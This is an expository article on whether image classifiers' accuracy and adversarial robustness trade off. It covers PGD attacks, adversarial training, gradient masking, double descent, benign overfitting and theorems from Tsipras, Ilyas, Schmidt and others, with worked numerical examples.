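# Generalisation and adversarial robustness: whether they trade off, and what training past zero training loss does to each

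## What generalisation, adversarial robustness and interpolation mean

Generalisation means accuracy on inputs not used in training. Adversarial robustness means accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. A model can generalise well without being robust. For example, an image classifier may label nearly all the photographs in a test set correctly, then fail on most of them after an attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The best-established defence against such attacks tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable. People also often keep training neural networks after they fit every training example, and it is not obvious how the extra training affects either kind of accuracy.

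Much of the evidence concerns image classifiers. Two small data sets recur, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

### Two risks

Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with parameters $\theta$, and let pairs of inputs and true labels $(x,y)$ follow some distribution $D$. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each prediction, larger for worse ones. The standard risk is the average loss on fresh inputs:

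$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

For the adversarial risk, an attacker may first add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, of size at most $\varepsilon$, and picks the worst one:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $1-R$ is the standard accuracy and $1-R_\varepsilon$ is the robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can always choose $\delta=0$. A gap between the two for a single model is therefore not evidence of a trade-off.

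A classifier can label an input correctly and still be vulnerable to a small change in it. Suppose a classifier takes two coordinates, computes the score $s=2x_1-x_2$, and answers "positive" whenever $s>0$. The input $(0.5,\,0.75)$ has the true label "positive" and scores 0.25, so the classifier gets it right. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.1 can lower the first and raise the second to get $(0.4,\,0.85)$, which scores −0.05, so the answer flips. The original input therefore counts as correct in standard accuracy but as an error in robust accuracy.

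The attacker in that example had a limit on the largest change to any coordinate, which is the ℓ∞ norm. Such an attacker can lower a linear score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.1\times3=0.3$. If the limit applies instead to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm), the most is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, about 0.22, and the same input is still classified correctly. A claim of robustness at radius 0.1 therefore has to state the norm. The difference between the norms grows with dimension, and changes too small to notice in any single pixel can add up to a large change in the score. If a linear score gave each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image a weight of size 1, an ℓ∞ attacker could move the score by 3,072ε and an ℓ2 attacker by only about 55ε.

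The radius must also be small enough that the true label does not change. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) includes this condition in its definition. On CIFAR-10 a common ℓ∞ radius is 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.031 if pixels run from 0 to 1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. That radius is too large because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell them apart.

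### Attacks, adversarial training and false robustness

Exact computation of the maximum inside the adversarial risk is intractable in general, so researchers approximate it with an attack. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts near the original input and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big),$$

which moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the result back inside the permitted radius.

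Adversarial training runs this attack during training. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a min-max problem, $\min_\theta R_\varepsilon(\theta)$, in which the inner maximisation attacks the current network and the outer minimisation changes the weights so that the attack does less harm. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and attacks afresh at the next batch because the network has changed. For CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps at radius 8. Standard accuracy was 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, at radius 0.3, standard accuracy fell much less, from 99.2% to 98.8%. The adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% of the digits correctly under the strongest attack in their tests, whereas a single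 gradient step reduced the standard network's accuracy to 6.4%.

They also give a geometric reason to expect that robustness requires a larger network. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the small boxes around those points, where each box contains everything the attacker can reach. Separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary, and hence a larger network. When they ran adversarial training against PGD on networks that were too small, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although standard training of the same networks worked.

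An attack may miss a perturbation that would fool the model, so it gives only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound (Uesato and colleagues). They attacked published defences with a method that doesn't need the model's gradients and instead estimates slopes from its outputs at nearby points. One defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% robust accuracy in its original evaluation to 0%.

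The commonest culprit is gradient masking. A model masks its gradients when they do not lead an attacker towards the misclassified inputs that exist nearby, whether because the gradients are zero, random or point the wrong way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on an effect of this kind. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The two others were both forms of adversarial training. Their list of warning signs is still useful:

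- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it;
- random sampling finds errors that PGD misses;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation falls short of 100% success.

Each of these is impossible, or nearly so, if the gradients guide the attack correctly. The problem persisted after 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that the loss surface of this later defence was so spiky that plain gradient descent was very unlikely to find adversarial examples.

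AutoAttack is the standard response to such failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which only queries the model's outputs. They ran the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test. AutoAttack is less likely than PGD alone to overestimate robust accuracy, but its figures are still upper estimates.

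### Zero training error is not zero training loss

Training error is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. Training loss is the average of the smoother quantity that the optimiser lowers. For classifiers, this quantity is usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) stress the difference in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* It matters because "fitted the training data" can refer to either.

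The two-input classifier from before illustrates the difference. If $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts its score $s$ to a probability, the cross-entropy on the positive example is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. At $s=0.25$ the label is right, so the error is zero, but the loss is 0.58. Multiplying both weights by 10 reduces the loss to 0.08, and multiplying the original weights by 1,000 reduces it below $10^{-108}$. Neither rescaling alters any of the classifier's decisions, so an attacker who could flip the answer with a change of 0.1 still can.

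Cross-entropy training therefore has no natural stopping point. Even after the model classifies every training example correctly, the loss is above zero for any finite weights and the gradient is generally nonzero, so the weights keep changing. Some of this change only makes the weights larger, as in the example, but some also changes their direction, and so the decision boundary. In certain settings, this change in direction increases the margin relative to the size of the weights.

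Squared loss behaves differently. If the target for a positive example is 1, the loss is $(s-1)^2$ and its gradient is proportional to $s-1$. A score of 0.25 gives the right label, but the gradient is still large, so training continues. At a score of exactly 1 the gradient is zero. Once the model fits every training target exactly, further steps change nothing unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, also contributes to the updates. "Training past zero error" can therefore mean a long period of change to the model under one loss function and a short one under another.

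Large weights can make a network appear more robust than it is. With the weights 1,000 times larger, the example's loss and its gradient with respect to the input are both too small to represent in single precision. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the attack fails and the input is counted as safe. Croce and Hein identify this underflow as one cause of gradient masking, and dividing the network's scores by a constant is enough to make the attack work again. Anyone who sees robust accuracy rise late in a long cross-entropy run has to rule this explanation out first.

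Ishida and colleagues considered it an open question whether reducing the training loss towards zero, after training error has already reached zero, helps on new inputs, and their experiments made them sceptical. They replaced the training loss $J$ with $|J-b|+b$ for a small constant $b$, so that the optimiser increases the loss whenever it falls below $b$. The model can still classify all its training examples correctly, but it cannot keep growing more confident about them. They report that this change improved test performance.

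### Models large enough to fit everything

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training set. It interpolates when it fits that set exactly or almost exactly. Papers define interpolation differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) equates it with zero training error, which a classifier can reach. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, use zero training risk, which under squared loss requires the model to match every target exactly. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, use a graded definition, in which a function interpolates to degree $\delta$ if its predictions are within $\delta$ of every training target.

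As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Textbooks long taught that interpolation is a mistake because they described only a U-shaped curve, in which test error falls as the model learns real structure and then rises as it fits noise. Belkin and colleagues tested larger models. They fitted linear combinations of $N$ random features to 10,000 MNIST digits under squared loss, choosing the solution with the smallest coefficients when several fitted equally well. Test error followed the U up to a sharp peak at $N=10{,}000$, the interpolation threshold, where the model had just enough features to fit the training data and was useless on new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They found the same shape for a small neural network trained on 4,000 digits, with the peak at about 40,000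 parameters, which is the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes.

A larger model can do better than a smaller one when both fit the data perfectly, because its solution can be smoother. At the interpolation threshold there is essentially one solution, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every point. With more parameters there are many solutions, and choosing the one with the smallest coefficient norm favours smooth functions. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues measured a scaled coefficient norm of about 695 for 40 random features and about 159 for 4,000. For linear least squares, gradient descent that starts near zero reaches the minimum-norm solution without an added penalty on the norm.

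Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, reproduced the curve in modern image networks and in translation models, most strongly when they replaced some training labels with random wrong ones. They also found a similar pattern during training. When the network is large enough and the labels are noisy, test error falls, rises around the point where training error approaches zero, and then falls again. They also remark that under adversarial training, robust test error peaked prominently as model size increased, even when all the labels were clean.

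The curve is less radical than it first appeared. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that linear models show it too and that physicists described it about three decades ago. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it is not expected to appear with early stopping and similar common precautions, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. The curve also does not imply that a larger model is always better. A full theory for deep networks is still missing, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

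Benign overfitting is a narrower idea: the model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible on new, unaltered inputs. The term comes from Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, who worked out when it happens for the minimum-norm solution. Order the directions in the input data by their variance, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$. Up to constants, label noise adds to the prediction error an amount proportional to

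$$\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $k^*$ is the number of high-variance directions, and $R_{k^*}$ is the effective number of remaining low-variance directions. With 1,000 examples, ten high-variance directions and 100,000 low-variance directions of equal variance, the sum is about 0.02. The noise is spread over so many low-variance directions that it barely affects predictions. The total variance must also be small compared with $n$ to preserve the signal.

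These conditions are demanding, and the theorem also assumes that the true relation is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the relation is not linear, benign overfitting generally does not occur in linear regression with squared loss. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the term "benign interpolation" instead, because "overfitting" already implies bad prediction. The definition does not cover adversarial robustness, since it concerns average error on unaltered inputs rather than error on the worst input within a radius.

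### Four comparisons that go by one name

When people speak of "the trade-off" between accuracy and robustness, they may have any of four comparisons in mind.

1. Standard against adversarial training of one architecture. The data and the network stay the same and only the training method changes, as in the step from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10.
2. One finished model against another. Two models on a leaderboard may differ in size, training data, architecture and method all at once, and the issue is whether the more accurate ones tend to be the less robust ones.
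3. Early against late in one training run. The same network appears twice, at two checkpoints.
4. The most accurate possible predictor against the most robust possible one. This compares the function that minimises $R$ with the function that minimises $R_\varepsilon$. No training takes place, and the answer depends only on the data distribution, the loss and the attacker's limits.

A result on one of these does not settle the others. Mądry and colleagues obtained opposite answers to two of them within a single paper. The change of training method lowered standard accuracy and raised robust accuracy. But when they kept to standard training and enlarged the network, standard accuracy and robustness to one-step attacks rose together. (One-step attacks are weak, so the second finding deserves less weight than the first.)

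Theorems about ideal predictors are similarly limited in what they imply about real networks. If the most accurate function and the most robust one differ, a model that has already reached the accuracy limit must lose some accuracy to become optimally robust. But a real network usually falls short of both limits and can improve in both accuracy and robustness. Even if a single function is both the most accurate and the most robust, adversarial training on a finite data set may fail to find it and may lose accuracy.

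Peng and Yang prove a variant of the ideal comparison for regression with noisy targets, showing how far average and worst-case error can diverge. A function can pass through every noisy training point and return to the true curve immediately beside it. These spikes barely affect the average error, which can still fall at the best possible rate as data is added. But an attacker can move an input onto the nearest spike, so the worst-case error of an exact interpolator does not achieve the best rate. Peng and Yang suggest that interpolation may be a key reason why deep networks are fragile. However, the extra error term in their theorem consists entirely of label noise, so the theorem does not support this explanation where labels are clean. It also does not describe how robustness changes from one checkpoint to the next. Even a careful comparison of checkpoints holds only for the training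 method that produced them, because longer standard training and longer adversarial training can move robust accuracy in opposite directions.

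## A constructed data set on which accuracy and robustness must conflict

The best argument that the trade-off is unavoidable is a theorem about ideal predictors. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a data distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. The proof is short, but establishing whether photographs resemble this distribution is much harder.

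### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. The rest are independent Gaussian variables that lean very slightly towards the label:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

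With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d=0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average and ignores $x_1$ is more accurate than one that uses only $x_1$, which is right 95% of the time.

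An attacker who can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$ can subtract $0.06y$ from every weak feature. This moves each weak feature's mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$ and reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to about 0.1%, even though the change is tiny compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1. The change is too small to flip $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only $x_1$ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

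### The bound and its proof

The theorem covers every classifier, not just the averaging one. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%.

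The proof uses only the attack described above. An example is "conflicting" if $x_1$ indicates one class while the weak features come from the distribution of the other, and "consistent" otherwise. On ordinary data the weak features come from the distribution of the true class, so an example is conflicting with probability $1-p$. The attack makes them follow the distribution of the wrong class, which changes this probability to $p$.

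Let $B$ be the rate at which the classifier answers with $x_1$ on conflicting examples, and $A$ the rate at which it contradicts both kinds of evidence on consistent ones. Both behaviours are errors on ordinary data, so

$$pA+(1-p)B\le\delta.$$

The attack turns both into correct answers, so the robust accuracy is $(1-p)A+pB$. Because $p\ge\tfrac12$, this is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}$ times the left-hand side above, which gives the bound.

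The factor of 19 arises because conflicts make up 95% of attacked examples and 5% of ordinary ones. A classifier has to follow $x_1$ to be right on the attacked conflicts, and following $x_1$ makes it wrong on the ordinary conflicts.

Between 95% and 100% standard accuracy, each extra point lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. Conversely, giving up about five points of standard accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that adversarial training makes this trade for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. For slightly larger $\eta$ and $p\le0.975$, standard training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ on both, losing standard accuracy because of the data set rather than a failure of the training method.

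The result depends heavily on the attacker's radius. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ instead of 0.06, the weak features are still positively correlated with the correct label after the attack, and the averaging classifier keeps about 97.7% accuracy.

Another objection, from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018), is that the attack changes the true label, because the other class is more probable given all the features of the attacked input. If a legitimate perturbation has to preserve the most probable label, the theorem does not apply to legitimate perturbations. Stutz and colleagues concede that this depends on the definition. For images, the true label usually means what a person would call the picture. Someone who noticed only $x_1$ would see no change, so under that definition the theorem still applies.

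### The same pattern in image classifiers

Tsipras and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size. Standard training reached 92.2% standard accuracy.

| Radius | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
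| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

At radius 8/255, standard accuracy rose to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell to 37.6% when half of each training batch consisted of unperturbed images. On MNIST, adversarial training at radius 0.1 did not reduce standard accuracy, which was 99.4%, compared with 99.3% under standard training. Adversarial training at radius 0.3 reduced it to 97.4%.

They also varied the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, much as other data augmentation does. With more examples, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. This fits the theorem, because a conflict caused only by scarce data should fade as data is added. But the experiment stops at the full training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show what happens with far more.

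A simpler experiment tests the mechanism more directly, using a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Each pixel is a feature whose correlation with the label is easy to compute. Standard training put weight even on weakly correlated pixels, whereas adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. The researchers then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

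### Predictive features that people do not notice

Pixels are poor features for a photograph, so extending the argument to deep networks takes a broader definition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the attacker has done its worst:

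$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

The average of the weak features has a correlation of about 0.95 with the label, and the attack reverses it to −0.95. The correlation of $x_1$ with the label starts lower, at 0.90, but the attack only reduces it to 0.84. Standard training does not favour $x_1$ for this, because the ordinary loss does not take into account how the attack changes each correlation.

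Ilyas and colleagues claim that photographs contain useful but non-robust features too, and that adversarial perturbations work by altering them. Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training image, pick a target class, and perturb the image slightly (ℓ2 radius 0.5) until the network assigns it to the target.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. To a person the new data set looks wrongly labelled: a picture of a dog, say, carries the label "cat".
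4. Train a fresh network on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. It should have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to change one network's predictions.

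A second version assigned targets by a fixed rule, so that each class took the label of the next. Visible content now consistently predicted the wrong label, so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would mislabel every dog in the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule. The fixed-rule figures are more convincing, because with random targets a little visible information about the target class can leak into the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that found a small leak of this kind.

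They also tried the reverse, using an adversarially trained network to build a new version of each training image that matched the original only in the features this network used. Standard training on the new images gave 85.4% standard accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.25, compared with 4.5% robust accuracy for standard training on the original images. Some of a network's fragility evidently comes from its training data. Adversarial training on the original images still gave much higher robust accuracy, 82.5% at the same radius.

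None of this shows that accuracy and robustness must conflict on photographs. The relabelling experiment shows that non-robust features are sufficient for a fair amount of accuracy, but the theorem depends on their being necessary for the highest accuracy, as they are when the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces a fragile one. They also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes, and cite perturbations built so that a network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their interpretation more directly.

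### A rival account: features stored in superposition

A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer with $n$ dimensions can represent more than $n$ features if it assigns them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates every other feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference is small enough for the network to suppress with a negative bias.

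An attacker can make the interference between features add up by slightly activating many that overlap with the same target feature. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.1 changes the target by 0.01, but activating all 100 by 0.1 changes it by 1. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that this accumulated interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one.

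The experimenters tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more features when most of them are zero on most inputs, so the experimenters could control superposition by changing how often features were zero. Adversarial vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip at one arrangement of the features. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one.

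The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker, because nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to decompose a network's activations into a small number of active features, on image classifiers of varying robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, though an indirect one.

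The superposition account can explain the relabelling result. If a perturbation towards "cat" activates many useful features that interfere with the network's "cat" feature, a second network can learn something real from it. The two accounts differ more over why robustness reduces accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the loss to the data and argue that no change to the network removes it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial training lowers accuracy because it reduces superposition, and therefore the network's capacity. If they are right, a larger network should lose less accuracy, since it has more room to keep its features apart.

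### How far apart the classes are

The theorem relies on the classes overlapping. A Gaussian feature can take any value, so any combination of weak features could come from either class. If the image classes are instead more than twice the attacker's radius apart, an attacker cannot move images of two different classes to the same point, so the conflict in the theorem cannot arise.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from every image in four data sets to the nearest training image with a different label. One of the data sets, SVHN, consists of photographs of house numbers.

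| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Distance needed (twice the usual radius ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

All the measured distances exceed $2\varepsilon$, although the researchers first had to remove a few duplicated, mislabelled or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST distances would exceed $2\varepsilon$ even at the radius of 0.3 that many papers use.

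Yang and colleagues then prove that if any two classes are at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than $r$. It assigns each input to the class that has the closest possible member. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer does not change. To show that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, they trained some with the test images included. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100.00% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on the test set. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

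The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The proof requires the whole distribution to be separated, but the measurements cover only a finite sample, and in high dimensions the points in a finite sample are almost always far apart. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the constructed data set, with the numbers used above, it is practically certain that every pair from opposite classes will differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. Separation at $\varepsilon=0.06$ requires a difference of only 0.12, so the sample would easily pass the test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict on the distribution it came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result extends to the distribution only if the samples represent it well.

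Separation also does not imply that a good classifier can be learned. When the images were given random labels, the distances between differently labelled images shrank, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they still exceeded twice the usual radius. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.098, and twice the radius is 0.062. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for those randomly labelled images too, although no training method could predict a random label on a new image. Similarly, the network trained with the test images shows that the architecture can represent a good solution, but not that training on other images would find it.

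Human vision is a more intuitive reason to think that an image classifier can be both accurate and robust, since perturbations of this size rarely affect people. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, adversarial training gave about 93% robust accuracy on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. The network had learned a boundary that kept its distance from nearly all the training images, but this did not carry over to most of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, narrowed the gap. On SVHN, they added dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the predictions on an image and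 on its perturbed version. Standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%.

### Perturbations on and off the data manifold

In the constructed data set, the attacked weak features look exactly like ordinary weak features of the other class. Stutz and colleagues checked whether attacked images also resemble real examples of something else, which offers another test of the construction. They assumed that real images lie on a data manifold, a low-dimensional set containing everything the source of the data can produce. Nobody knows this set exactly for photographs, so they generated their own data set from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, rotated, sheared and scaled. Every possible image corresponds to some choice of letter, font and transformation.

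Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. When the researchers looked for the closest valid letter to an attacked image, keeping its font and class fixed, they nearly always got the original back. The attacked image was not a typical letter of any class, unlike in the theorem. This doesn't necessarily contradict the relabelling experiment, because a perturbation can point mostly away from the manifold and still contain a faint pattern that correlates with the target class on real images.

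Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold, by changing a letter's position, rotation, shear and scale instead of its pixels. These attacks succeeded less often as the networks were trained on more images and their test error fell. This is expected, because a misclassified valid letter is a generalisation error. Training against such attacks improved standard accuracy, especially with few training images.

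The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks, by contrast, barely changed when Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, even though standard training produced more accurate networks. They infer that better generalisation does not reduce robustness if the architecture and training method stay the same. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the attack succeeded almost every time against some of the networks, so their robustness could hardly have fallen further. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found instead that smaller perturbations tended to fool the more accurate ones. Stutz and colleagues point out that those models differed in architecture and training as well as in accuracy.

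Test error and attack success were clearly related only with adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues attribute its usual loss of accuracy to a harder learning problem, since the network has to handle noise-like patterns from off the manifold as well as the letters. With roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images, adversarial training matched standard training's accuracy on unperturbed images.

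## When the conflict comes from too little data

The letter experiment suggests another explanation for the trade-off. An accurate and robust classifier may exist, but finding it may take more data than finding one that is merely accurate. If so, a large enough training set would remove the conflict, whereas no amount of data would remove it for the data set that Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

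### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust accuracy can need far more training examples than standard accuracy. Their data have two equally likely classes and $d$ coordinates:

$$y\in\{+1,-1\},\qquad x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\,\sigma^2I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma=c\,d^{1/4}.$$

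The vector $\theta^*$ is unknown, and $c$ is a small constant. A single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ of up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough, and every learning algorithm needs at least about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

Some numbers make the reason visible. Let $d$ be one million, let every coordinate of $\theta^*$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\sigma=16$.

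1. The learner multiplies its one example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 16, so any single weight is almost worthless.
2. On a new input the classifier adds up a million products. The signal contributes about 1,000,000 towards the right answer. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 256,000, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.
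3. An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.25$ can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the noise does not cancel. The average absolute weight is about 12.8, so the score drops by 3.2 million and the classifier is almost always wrong.
4. With 20 examples the learner can average them. The average absolute weight falls to about 3.0 and the attack now costs 740,000, less than the signal. Robust accuracy is above 99.9%.

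If the weights were $\theta^*$ itself, the attack would reduce the margin by only 250,000. So an accurate and robust classifier exists, but the learner can't find it from one example.

The lower bound covers every algorithm, not just averaging. Suppose the coordinates of $\theta^*$ come from a standard Gaussian, and let $z$ be the best estimate of $\theta^*$ after $n$ examples. Given those examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian centred on $z$, and a new negative input follows one centred on $-z$ with the same spread. If no coordinate of $z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $z$ from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, and no classifier beats chance. A typical coordinate of $z$ has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ coordinates is roughly $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. The largest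 coordinate stays below $\varepsilon$ as long as $n$ is below about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\log d)$, which is where the $\sqrt d$ and the logarithm come from.

This attack cancels only what can be learned about the classes from the training examples. Unlike the attack in the inherent-conflict theorem, it therefore fails once there are enough examples.

The theorem describes how the data requirement grows with the dimension $d$, but it is of little use for predicting how much data a particular task needs. Its constants are unspecified, and for CIFAR-10 images, where $d=3{,}072$, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is at most about 3.5 when $\varepsilon\le1/4$.

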